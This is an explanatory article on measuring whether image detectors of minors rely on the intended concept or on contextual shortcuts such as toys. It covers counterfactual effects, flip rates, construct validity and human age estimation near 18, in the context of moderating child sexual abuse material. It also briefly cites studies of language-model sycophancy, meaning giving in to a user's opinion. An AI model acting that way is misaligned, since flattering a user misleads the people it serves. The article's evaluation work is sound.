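# Testing whether detectors of children and other protected categories rely on the intended concept

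## What the detectors do and what a shortcut is

Detectors of protected categories are programs that decide whether an image shows someone from a group covered by special rules. Minors are the main example. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier et al., 2025) lists some of the rules: platforms ban or restrict pictures of minors drinking or smoking, limit how much accounts can earn from content that includes minors, and prohibit child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make, possess or share in most jurisdictions. People cannot review every upload, so software makes the first decision and often the only one.

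A detector of children might flag a photograph of a 35-year-old woman sitting among building blocks on a playroom floor, but miss a ten-year-old sitting at a desk in an office. It may be responding to playrooms, because most of the playrooms in its training images had children in them. If so, its learned category (the set of images it in fact flags) differs from the stated category (a person under 18), even if the two coincide on nearly every ordinary photograph. But the detector could also have made these errors because the child had turned away from the camera and the woman looks very young. Which explanations are possible depends on how the detector works.

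### Four designs

Most image-based tools for detecting minors start from the face, as far as Kireev and colleagues could establish. A face detector draws a box around each face, a second model estimates an age for each box as a number or a range, and a rule compares the youngest estimate with 18. Amazon's commercial service Rekognition returns a range. Kireev and colleagues tested it with two rules, one comparing the bottom of the range with 18 and the other comparing the midpoint. A face with a range of 15 to 21 counts as a child under the first rule and as an adult under the second. If the software finds no face, the answer is "no child", whatever else the picture contains. So if a child in an office is facing away from the camera, the software misses the child because it finds no face, and the office plays no part.

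This design suits age checks, where a person looks into a camera on purpose. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a common arrangement. For a legal limit of 18, the system asks for some other proof of age unless the estimate reaches 25. Cropping to the face only partly prevents other things from affecting the estimate. The NIST team ran six commercial algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by an artist who has photographed himself daily since 2000, and the estimates changed by between 1.6 and 2.9 years on average from one day's picture to the next. For the years in which he used one camera model and one pose, the team attributed the variation to clothing, hair, room lighting and sensor noise, none of which should affect an age estimate.

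A second design uses the body as well as the face. The software crops each person's face and whole figure and feeds both crops to a single model. *MiVOLO* (2023) describes one such system. During training, its developers blanked out the face in half of the samples that had a usable body crop, and the body in a tenth of samples, so the model had to learn to work with either one alone. It was most accurate with both. Such a model can still give an answer when the face is hidden, but the body crop also includes clothes and some background.

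Moderation systems often classify the whole image instead. Developers collect images labelled "child" or "no child" and train a neural network until its output matches the labels. The network need not estimate age as an intermediate step, and it can use any part of the picture, including the background. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier whose input and output fit this pattern. It takes an uploaded image and returns one of three labels (no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, photorealistic child). A picture of both an adult and a child should be labelled "child". OpenAI also runs a separate classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find CSAM that is not yet in any database of known files. Investigators use similar classifiers for forensic triage, ordering the files on a seized device so that a human examiner sees the most likely matches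 first.

The newest design uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested two prompts with the open model LLaVA. One asked only whether the image contained a child, and the other defined "child" first. They wanted to keep pictures of children out of an image generator's training data. Combining the model's answers with a keyword search of the captions removed 27 per cent of a dataset of about 2.3 million images. Multimodal models are also used in moderation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a reasoning model that checks both the pictures users supply and the pictures the generator produces against written policies. An operator can write the stated category into a VLM's prompt word for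 word, but only testing can show whether the model's answers follow that wording.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector usually bases its yes or no on a score, a number that rises with the estimated likelihood that the image shows a child. (An age estimate is also a score, but lower values indicate a child.) The detector flags an image when its score reaches a set value, called the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector catches more children but also flags more adults. OpenAI tuned the classifier described in its 2025 addendum to label borderline cases "child", and accepted that it would flag some young-looking adults by mistake.

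The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of images of children that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without children that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that show a child. The table shows rounded counts, calculated by applying the rates that Kireev and colleagues measured for Rekognition under the bottom-of-the-range rule to the 1,675 images with a child and 8,262 images without one in their test set.

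| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child in the image | 1,074 | 601 | 1,675 |
| No child in the image | 421 | 7,841 | 8,262 |

The service flags 1,074 of the 1,675 images of children, a TPR of 64 per cent, and 421 of the 8,262 images without children, an FPR of 5 per cent. Its precision is 72 per cent, because 1,074 of the 1,495 flagged images show children. Under the midpoint rule, the service flags about 52 fewer images of children and about 214 fewer images without children. Which rule is better depends on the use, because missing a child is a more serious error in a search for abuse material than in the choice of an advertisement.

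Precision also depends on how common children are in the images. Suppose that only one picture in a hundred shows a child. With the same TPR and FPR, the detector would produce 64 correct flags and about 505 wrong ones in 10,000 pictures, and its precision would drop to 11 per cent.

The definition of the category matters just as much. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports a test of an under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. The classifier flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children, a recall of 98 per cent, with a precision of 81 per cent. Of its 366 wrong flags, 323 were of fictitious children, such as cartoon characters, which counted as errors because OpenAI's policy allows them. Kireev and colleagues count a drawn child as a child. By that definition, the same outputs have a precision of 98 per cent, but recall falls to 71 per cent because the classifier did not flag most of the fictitious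 children.

In an age check, "positive" means old enough, so a false positive in the NIST reports is a minor whom the software accepts as an adult. A detector of children would record the same mistake as a false negative. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 0.017 as the lowest false positive rate in one update of NIST's test, which is the share of under-age faces wrongly accepted as old enough.

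### Shortcuts

All of these rates compare outputs with labels, so they do not show which feature of the image produced the output. A detector can have good rates while relying on the wrong feature. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the label means. For example, if 90 per cent of the pictures of children in a collection contain toys, and 5 per cent of the other pictures do, a rule that flags only toys would have a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent. It would beat the age estimator in the table without assessing age.

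*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that relies on such a feature. The rule does well on new images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ from them in some systematic way. In the paper's simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each separate the two, and nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended feature. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape.

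Larger systems fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector whose accuracy was surprisingly low on X-rays from new hospitals. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

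Shortcut failures require training data in which something other than the intended concept correlates with the label, and a training method that doesn't discourage relying on it. Photographs of cows often include grass, and photographs of children often include birthday parties or playgrounds. Training favours whatever separates the labels, whether or not it is the intended concept. More data does not fix this by itself, because a billion pictures from the web still reflect what people like to photograph and where.

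Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a property, such as "is a person less than 18 years old", together with a function that returns "true" for every image depicting something with that property. A trained detector is another function from images to true or false. The two functions can disagree on the child in the office even if they agree on every image in a test set. A detector can also rely on a shortcut only in part. If its score combines evidence from the face with evidence from the room, the playroom changes the decision only for people whose faces put them near the threshold.

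### Three sorts of cue

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what the label means, which is less clear for age than for stars and moons. Some cases are still easy. A detector that responds to facial structure is using an effect of age itself, since growth changes the proportions of the skull and jaw, and later the skin changes too. Toys, classrooms and school uniforms are clearly shortcuts because they only accompany childhood, and removing a toy from a picture doesn't change the age of the person in it. Cues like these, which lie outside the person's face and body, are contextual cues.

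Height and bodily proportions fall between the two, and how to classify them is debatable. They can be defended as evidence because they belong to the person and change with growth. The law still applies when a face is hidden, and Kireev and colleagues labelled partly visible bodies as children whenever they could tell. But height is weaker evidence than it seems, because some adults are short and many fifteen-year-olds have nearly finished growing. A single photograph also has no built-in scale, so a viewer or a model has to judge height against a door or a chair, which makes the decision depend partly on the surroundings. A detector should be able to use proportions to recognise a toddler from behind, but it should not use them to flag short women as children.

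Meta's public account of its own system shows how awkward this middle group is. In May 2026 Meta announced that its AI would scan photos and videos on Instagram and Facebook for signs that a user is under 13. Help Net Security's *Meta’s AI will scan height and bone structure to detect under-13 users* (2026) quotes the original announcement, which gave "height or bone structure" as examples of the cues. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) no longer contains those words. A correction of 31 July states that the system uses no biometric data to decide whether someone is under age and recognises "general visual patterns" instead. The new wording is less informative about what the system has learned, since a visual pattern could be a jawline or a shelf of toys. Meta released no accuracy figures at the launch, according to eWeek's *Meta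 Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*. Holt (2026), in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*, reported in November that the company would extend its age detection further, including on Facebook and Threads.

The same company openly uses contextual cues when it judges accounts rather than single images. It looks for birthday posts and mentions of school grades and, according to Fortune (2026), also considers when people log in, since someone offline during the school day is probably of school age. People disagree about whether context can be legitimate evidence of age. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so whoever tests a detector has to decide beforehand which cues it may use.

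The same problem can affect a rule about any kind of person or scene, because a system has to recognize that kind before it can apply the rule. OpenAI's 2026 system card includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people among its lesser categories. A filter for religious figures may respond to robes and haloes, and would then miss a prophet in a business suit. Similarly, if a platform bans nudity but exempts medical images, its detector may rely on white coats, which are much easier to detect than a medical purpose.

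## Measuring the gap between the stated category and the learned one

Suppose a detector of children gives each image a score. The score starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.3 if the person is a child and by 0.5 if toys are present. The detector flags images that score at least 0.5. Real detectors are far more complicated, but this formula shows how much age and toys each add to the score, so we can easily check whether a measure of reliance gives a sensible answer. The test set contains 500 children, 475 of them with toys, and 500 adults, 25 of them with toys.

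| Image | Number | Score | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with toys | 475 | 0.9 | Flag | Yes |
| Child without toys | 25 | 0.4 | No flag | No |
| Adult with toys | 25 | 0.6 | Flag | No |
| Adult without toys | 475 | 0.1 | No flag | Yes |

The detector is right about 950 of the 1,000 images, but its decisions always follow the toys. Children score 0.875 on average and adults 0.125. Only 0.3 of this 0.75 difference comes from age. The other 0.45 comes from the toys, which 95 per cent of the children have and only 5 per cent of the adults do. Comparing average scores alone would therefore miss the reliance on toys and make the response to age look stronger than it is.

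### Effects on the score

To separate the two contributions, a tester has to change one factor and hold the other fixed. Write f(a, s, u) for the score of an image, where a is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, s is 1 if toys are present and 0 if not, and u stands for everything else in the picture. Then:

Average effect of age = mean of f(1, s, u) − f(0, s, u)

Average effect of surroundings = mean of f(a, 1, u) − f(a, 0, u)

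Each mean is taken over all the images in the test set. The example gives the correct values, 0.3 for age and 0.5 for surroundings. With a real detector, the tester needs a counterfactual edit of each image, which is a copy in which one factor differs and the rest is meant to stay the same. Image-editing software, for instance, can make these copies.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect for image classifiers as E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]. Here E is an average, f is the classifier's output, C is the concept, and "do" means that the tester sets the concept instead of selecting images that happen to have it. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars were green. Even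 so, recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero, but a method based on correlations gave colour the highest possible importance.

A lopsided training set is a reason to test for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model uses one. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves that a model's sensitivity to a spurious feature can't be calculated from that feature's relation to the label alone, because the other features matter as well.

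Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease in brain scans from nine sites. They removed one attribute at a time from the network's internal activations and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Removing the scanning site lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing the patient's sex changed it by only 0.004. The classifier was therefore using the site as a shortcut but hardly using sex.

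An average effect can be zero because opposite effects cancel, for example if toys raise the score by 0.4 indoors and lower it by 0.4 outdoors. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies the same ideas to text, also defines an effect for each input, so a tester could see the cancellation. The definition of an average effect also assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues concede that this fails when concepts exclude each other. The assumption is hard to meet for age, since a bearded man cannot become a ten-year-old and keep the beard.

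### Flipped decisions

Operators act on decisions, so the second pair of measures counts how often an edit changes one. Let d(a, s, u) be 1 if the detector flags the image and 0 if it does not:

Age flip rate = share of images for which d(1, s, u) ≠ d(0, s, u)

Surroundings flip rate = share of images for which d(a, 1, u) ≠ d(a, 0, u)

In the example, turning a child into an adult lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 when toys are present and from 0.4 to 0.1 when they are not. Neither change crosses the 0.5 threshold, so the age flip rate is zero. Adding or removing toys moves the score between 0.4 and 0.9 for a child and between 0.1 and 0.6 for an adult. Both changes cross the threshold, so the surroundings flip rate is 100 per cent. Age has three-eighths of the weight in the score, but the detector's decisions depend only on whether toys are present.

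Flip rates on their own are misleading too, because they depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers it to 0.35, the detector also detects the children without toys, and accuracy rises to 97.5 per cent. The age edit now flips every image without toys and the toy edit flips every adult, so both flip rates are 50 per cent. The effects on the score are still 0.3 and 0.5, because the model has not changed. A tester therefore has to report both the score effects, which describe what the model has learned, and the flip rates, which describe what it does at one threshold.

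Studies of language models have run into the same problem. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) examined how models allocate medical resources between two people. The study's largest average shift in probability occurred in DeepSeek V4 Flash when one person was a caregiver. Yet only 19 per cent of DeepSeek's decisions flipped, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5-mini, because DeepSeek often started further below the 0.5 cut-off.

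*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) deals with this for sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to a user's opinion. It sorts test items into five groups by how firmly the model held its first answer, compares results only within each group, and reports the size of the push alongside the flip rate. A tester of child detectors could similarly sort images by distance from the threshold. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a single flip rate counts corrected mistakes together with new ones. In the toy example, removing toys while keeping the original threshold corrects 25 wrong flags of adults and causes the detector to miss 475 children.

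A flip rate can even miss a shortcut completely. Suppose another detector starts with a score of 0.1 and adds 0.3 for a child, 0.3 for toys and 0.3 for a school uniform, with a threshold of 0.5. In its test set, every child has both toys and a uniform, and no adult has either. Removing one of these cues lowers a child's score from 1.0 to 0.7, and adding one raises an adult's from 0.1 to 0.4. No single edit flips any decision, but the detector would miss a child who had neither cue and flag an adult who had both.

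*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves for a simple linear model that training can produce this pattern. In an experiment with neural networks that classified cats and dogs, a shortcut search that relied only on flips stopped too early for this reason. Alavi's procedure instead ranks edits by how far they move the score.

Alavi also gives a correction for faulty edits. If a share δ of the edits alters what was meant to stay fixed, the true flip rate is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − δ. With a measured rate of 18 per cent and one faulty edit in ten, the true rate is at most 20 per cent, and it could be as low as 9 per cent if every faulty edit caused a flip.

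A VLM that answers only "yes" or "no" provides no score to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with language models that judge scientific claims. They asked each model for a graded verdict and applied their own cut-offs, which gave them a score and a choice of thresholds for every model. But a model may grade coarsely, and then some of its apparent insensitivity comes from the scale.

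### Images on which the cues disagree

Some images separate the cues without any editing, because they show a child without toys or an adult with them. Two more measures use such images:

Conflict accuracy = share of correct decisions among images with a ≠ s

Worst-slice gap = accuracy on all images − accuracy on the worst slice

A slice is a subset of test images that share a property. With its threshold back at 0.5, the toy detector gets all 50 conflict images wrong, so its conflict accuracy is zero and its worst-slice gap is 95 percentage points. On a new test set with all four combinations equally common, its accuracy would be 50 per cent.

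Ordinary test sets can hide this gap because they usually share the correlations of the training data. Measuring accuracy separately on each slice of the test set, such as children without toys, helps, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that small slices make results unreliable. If a detector is right about 20 of 25 children without toys, its accuracy on that slice is 80 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 59 to 93 per cent. The number of slices also grows quickly, with five yes-or-no cues giving 32 combinations for children alone. The lowest of many noisy accuracy estimates is likely to be below the true accuracy for its slice.

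*UNMASK* (2026) turns conflict images into a quick screening test for text classifiers. Applied to toys, the test would compare how often the detector flags adults with toys and adults without them. In the example, these rates are 100 per cent and zero. A difference like this is good grounds for suspicion, but adults who pose with toys may also be younger than other adults. *UNMASK* therefore uses the comparison only to choose which features to test with counterfactual edits.

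Researchers disagree about how much conflict images can show about which features a classifier relies on. The best-known test of this kind, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), used 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard image classifiers, tended to classify the images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape.

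Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that a model may follow the more conspicuous cue when two conflict, even if it depends on that cue less in ordinary pictures, so they weakened one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed out texture, but only 28 per cent when they scrambled local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, replied that the scrambling may have destroyed more information than the smoothing. When they compared blurred and distorted images with similar estimated losses of information, all five CNNs did worse on the blurred ones, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture. But they had also replaced the scrambling with a smoother distortion, so matching the information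 loss may not explain the whole reversal.

The strength of each cue also affects the results of conflict tests. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) varied the size of the textured area and found that the measured preference for texture rose with it. Cues for age and surroundings vary in strength too. A toddler differs from an adult far more visibly than a seventeen-year-old does, and a room full of toys is a stronger cue than one teddy bear. Accuracy on a conflict test is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which ages and surroundings the images paired.

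### When the cues never separate

Only the 50 conflict images in the test set provide information about which cue drives the decisions. Without them, every child in the set would have toys and no adult would. The toy detector would then give every child 0.9 and every adult 0.1. So would a detector with the formula 0.1 + 0.8a, which uses only age, and one with the formula 0.1 + 0.8s, which uses only toys. The scores would be identical for all three detectors, even though the average effect of age is 0.3 for the first, 0.8 for the second and zero for the third.

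Any statistic a tester calculates from these images, their labels and the scores must be the same for all three. This includes accuracy, error rates, correlations and every breakdown by slice, and a million more images of the same sort would not help. No observational test, meaning one that only records outputs on images as they occur, can separate two cues that always occur together. To tell them apart, the tester has to edit a picture, or find or stage one that shows a child without toys.

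Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which means that every combination of the factors must have some chance of occurring. Images from several sources can meet this condition, but only if the sources differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which the intended feature becomes identifiable. It requires every spurious component to show up in some difference between the sources. For example, adding a second photo collection doesn't help separate children from toys if children always have toys in both collections.

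### Equal accuracy, different cues

The training algorithm faces the same ambiguity as the tester, as in the example of the stars and moons. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out images from the same source. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

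Their experiment with language models bears more directly on shortcuts. They trained 100 models to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how closely the links between professions and gender in each model's ratings followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. Models trained by the same procedure, with similar test results, therefore relied on gender to very different degrees.

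In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models together under a constraint that forced them to work differently, and the models found predictive features that ordinary training ignores. A developer of a child detector could use this method to find out which other cues would fit the training data. The detector also needs a new test of reliance each time it is retrained, even on the same images, because the new version may rely on other cues.

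### Construct validity

These tests examine what measurement theory calls construct validity. A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language-model benchmarks, traces the idea to psychological tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity differs from reliability, since a child detector that returns the same answer every time is reliable even if the answer depends on toys.

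*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several components of construct validity. Content validity requires a measure to cover every relevant part of the construct, so a detector of minors has to work for teenagers as well as toddlers. Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same construct. Agreement is not enough, because the toy detector would agree with a perfect age estimator on 95 per cent of the test images. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) therefore adds a requirement that goes back to Messick's 1995 work, that the result must come from the process the construct specifies and not from surface features that accompany it. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) similarly requires variation in text-based measures to come from the intended construct and not from topic, style or length.

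In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that the usual checks, including accuracy, calibration and robustness, cannot establish that a model measures what it is meant to measure. She imagines two machine-learning thermometers that pass the standard tests but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature. An engineer would conclude that at least one does not measure temperature reliably. Likewise, if two child detectors have the same accuracy but disagree systematically about fifteen-year-olds, at least one is not measuring whether a person is under 18.

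Chen and colleagues reduce construct validity to two testable conditions: the verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the construct, and must change when an edit changes it. For a child detector, the first rate is 1 minus the surroundings flip rate. The second is the age flip rate, which counts only edits that move the person across the age of 18, however small the visible change. Making a 30-year-old man look 60 doesn't count, because the verdict should stay the same even though the picture changes a great deal.

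A detector can do well on one rate and badly on the other. One that never flags anything passes the first condition perfectly and fails the second completely, so a low surroundings flip rate doesn't by itself show that a detector relies on the intended concept. Chen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the seven language models they tested as judges. The models' verdicts stayed the same in 94.5 per cent of the cases where they should have, but changed in only 31.9 per cent of the cases where they should have.

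### Which images go into the average

All of these measures are averages or shares, so a single number for the gap can depend on the images used to compute it. The toy detector's accuracy is 95 per cent on one set and 50 per cent on another. Flip rates can also vary. With the threshold at 0.35, the age edit flips only images without toys, so in a collection where 90 per cent of the images contain toys, the age flip rate would be 10 per cent instead of 50. The score effects stay at 0.3 and 0.5 in any collection, but only because the formula adds age and toys independently.

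Real detectors probably do not combine cues so neatly, so a cue's average effect may apply only to the set of images used to measure it. Suppose toys add 0.5 to the score when the face is hidden but only 0.1 when it is visible. If h is the share of images with hidden faces, the average effect of toys is 0.1 + 0.4h. This is 0.12 in a set of selfies with 5 per cent hidden faces and 0.34 in a set with 60 per cent hidden faces.

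De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed a survey experiment in which people chose between invented political candidates. When every combination of traits was equally common, being a woman had an average effect of −0.09 percentage points for congressional candidates, which is practically zero. When the researchers weighted the combinations to resemble real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

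Ratios are even more fragile. In *Measuring What Matters*, Thomas, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) propose scoring models that outline cell nuclei in microscope images by dividing the effect of blurring the cells by the effect of correcting the background. For one model, the blur lowered accuracy by 0.006 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the background correction raised it from 0.02 to 0.90, so the ratio was 0.007. A stronger blur would probably have produced a larger ratio, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the chosen edits. Even the score's direction is unclear, because they mark lower values as better, although a model that relied on the cells should lose more accuracy from the blur and so have a higher ratio. For the toy detector, the ratio of the age effect to the toy effect is 0.6 when calculated from scores and zero when calculated from flips.

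The objection therefore applies to any single figure reported without a description of the images. Reliance can still be measured, because the average effect is well defined once the tester names a collection of images. Goyal and colleagues include the process that generates the images in their definition. Separate effects for each slice of the images are more useful still. If toys add 0.1 when faces are visible and 0.5 when they are hidden, the average for any mixture lies between those values, and an operator who knows what share of its own images have hidden faces can calculate it.

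## Apparent age and recorded age as the correct answer

All of these measures require a known correct answer. The toy example specified who was a child, but with real photographs the tester has to find out. The tester can calculate a person's chronological age from their birth date and the date of the photograph. If there are no such records, or if the test concerns appearance, the tester can ask several people how old the person seems and use the average as the apparent age. If a 16-year-old looks 19 to these observers, a detector that answers "adult" is wrong by chronological age but right by apparent age.

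### What laws and policies refer to

British law on indecent images of children defines a child as anyone under 18 (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017, *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The offences cover computer-generated "pseudo-photographs" as well as photographs. A computer-generated person has no birth date, so the definition can only be applied to those pictures by appearance. Police often don't know who the person in a real photograph is either, so an analyst has to estimate the age from the picture. Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) interviewed five British police analysts for *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*. One said that analysts have to be satisfied that a picture shows a child and also consider whether a jury would be confident of it.

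Germany has a second age limit at 14, so its analysts must separate images of children under 14 from images of older minors, according to *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces* (2021). A detector that only outputs "under 18" or "not under 18" cannot make that distinction.

Kireev and colleagues report that many jurisdictions include apparent age in their definition of CSAM, and that some also apply the relevant laws to fictional depictions. Under a definition that includes apparent age, an image may count as CSAM even if the person in it is proven to have been 20.

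Staff in British shops use a customer's apparent age to decide whether to ask for identification, then the birth date on the document to decide whether to make the sale. Under the Challenge 25 policy, which Davis and Attard‐Johnson (2022) describe in *Your ID, please?*, they ask anyone who looks under 25, although the legal limit is 18. The age checks in the NIST report work the same way, with software in place of the shop assistant.

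### Splitting the error

When a tester has both ages for the same photograph, the error of an age estimate splits into two parts:

Total error = (estimate − apparent age) + (apparent age − chronological age)

The table shows three possible age estimates for a 16-year-old whom raters put at 19 on average. Its last two columns show whether the resulting decision, "under 18" or "not under 18", is correct by each label.

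| Model's estimate | Total error | Part from the model | Part from appearance | Correct by record? | Correct by appearance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4 | +1 | +3 | No | Yes |
| 17 | +1 | −2 | +3 | Yes | No |
| 16 | 0 | −3 | +3 | Yes | No |

Suppose a person's recorded age is 16 and raters estimate it as 19. A model that answers 20 is four years above the recorded age, but three of those years come from the way the person looks. A model that answers 17 is only one year above the recorded age, because its answer is two years below the raters' estimate and this partly cancels their three-year overestimate.

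Only the model's part can be evidence of a shortcut in the detector, because the appearance part is the same whatever the detector outputs. If the model's part averages −4 years for adults photographed among toys and about zero for other adults, the toys, or something that goes with them, are probably lowering the estimates, and the tester has a good reason to try counterfactual edits. A single large value is much weaker evidence, because it might be random error. The model may also have detected real signs of age that the raters missed.

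The last row of the table shows a weakness of using recorded age as the only label. A model might predict 16 because the person is wearing a school uniform. Its total error is zero even though it did not use the face.

Apparent age has a different weakness, because raters also look at the surroundings. When the police staff in the 2017 study by Kloess and colleagues couldn't judge from the face and body alone, they considered the type of room and whether it contained toys. Labels from such raters already include the effect of the room. For example, raters might judge a 20-year-old woman in a playroom to be 17 from the whole photograph, but 20 from a crop showing only her. If the detector estimates 17, the model's part of the error is zero measured against the first label and −3 years measured against the second. A tester looking for contextual shortcuts should therefore collect apparent ages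 from crops. Collecting them from whole photographs as well shows how much the raters rely on the surroundings.

*A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for human observers. It separates bias, which is the average perceived age minus the chronological age, from the spread of individual answers around the average perceived age. The usual measure, the mean absolute error, mixes the two because it compares each answer with the chronological age. In two experiments with adult faces, the mean absolute error rose steadily with the age of the person pictured, but the spread rose only until about 60 and then fell. Much of the error for older faces was therefore bias, with observers agreeing fairly well on an age that was too low. Young adults look about four years older than they are, on average. If that also holds just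 below 18, which these experiments did not test, many older teenagers will look like adults.

### How well people judge age near 18

*The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases* (Ratnayake, Obertová and colleagues, 2014) reports the most favourable results. Experts estimated the ages of 50 girls and young women from frontal photographs of their faces. The people photographed were aged 10 to 19 and came from Germany, Italy and Lithuania. The average error was 1.63 years for the experts and 1.47 years for a computer program. For laypeople it was 1.84 years, according to *Juvenile Age Estimation from Facial Images* (Ferguson and Wilkinson, 2017).

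Ratnayake and colleagues conclude that age estimates from the face are reasonably accurate up to the age of 18. But an error of a year or two matters far more at 17 than at 12, because it can move the estimate to 18 or over. If the experts' errors followed a normal curve centred on the true age, the experts would estimate 18 or over about 31 per cent of the time for a person of exactly 17 and 2.5 per cent of the time for a person of exactly 14.

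Ferguson and Wilkinson are more pessimistic. They showed 504 people 30 photographs of white European children, cropped to the face and hair. For 20 of the faces, participants gave an age in years. They were exactly right 16.5 per cent of the time and within a year 42.8 per cent of the time, with errors ranging from 8 years too low to 14 years too high. For the other 10 faces, participants chose one of four age bands and were right 65.5 per cent of the time. The 41 participants who worked with children did no better than the rest.

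The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. If errors were normally distributed and averaged 1.84 years, about 48 per cent of whole-year estimates would fall within a year of the true age, which is not far from 42.8 per cent. The larger study provides little evidence about the legal boundary, because only one of its 30 faces belonged to someone over 15.

Physically mature people are harder to judge, because most visible changes of growth are over. Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues (2009), in *The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material*, found major uncertainty about whether such people were above or below 18, and urged courts to treat these estimates with extreme caution. According to Kloess and colleagues, the study's participants judged lawful pictures of women known to be adults, and forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists did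 no better than laypeople. A test that includes only adults can measure how often people mistake adults for minors, but not how often they mistake minors for adults.

Investigators rarely have recorded ages, so studies of their work mostly measure agreement between them. In the 2021 study, Kloess and colleagues had the five analysts estimate ages in 99 images from closed cases. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all raters give identical answers, was 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.75). It rose to 0.73 when a constant difference between analysts didn't count as disagreement. For the same images, one analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7. The highest and lowest estimates for an image typically differed by four to five years, and in one case by 14.

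Most of these gaps would not change an under-18 label. No analyst gave an age above 16 for any image, and a child whom one analyst puts at four and another at nine gets the same label from both. In the interviews, the analysts said that ages between 16 and 20 were the hardest to judge. All five also found boys and non-White children harder to judge, and one suggested that this was because analysts see fewer of them.

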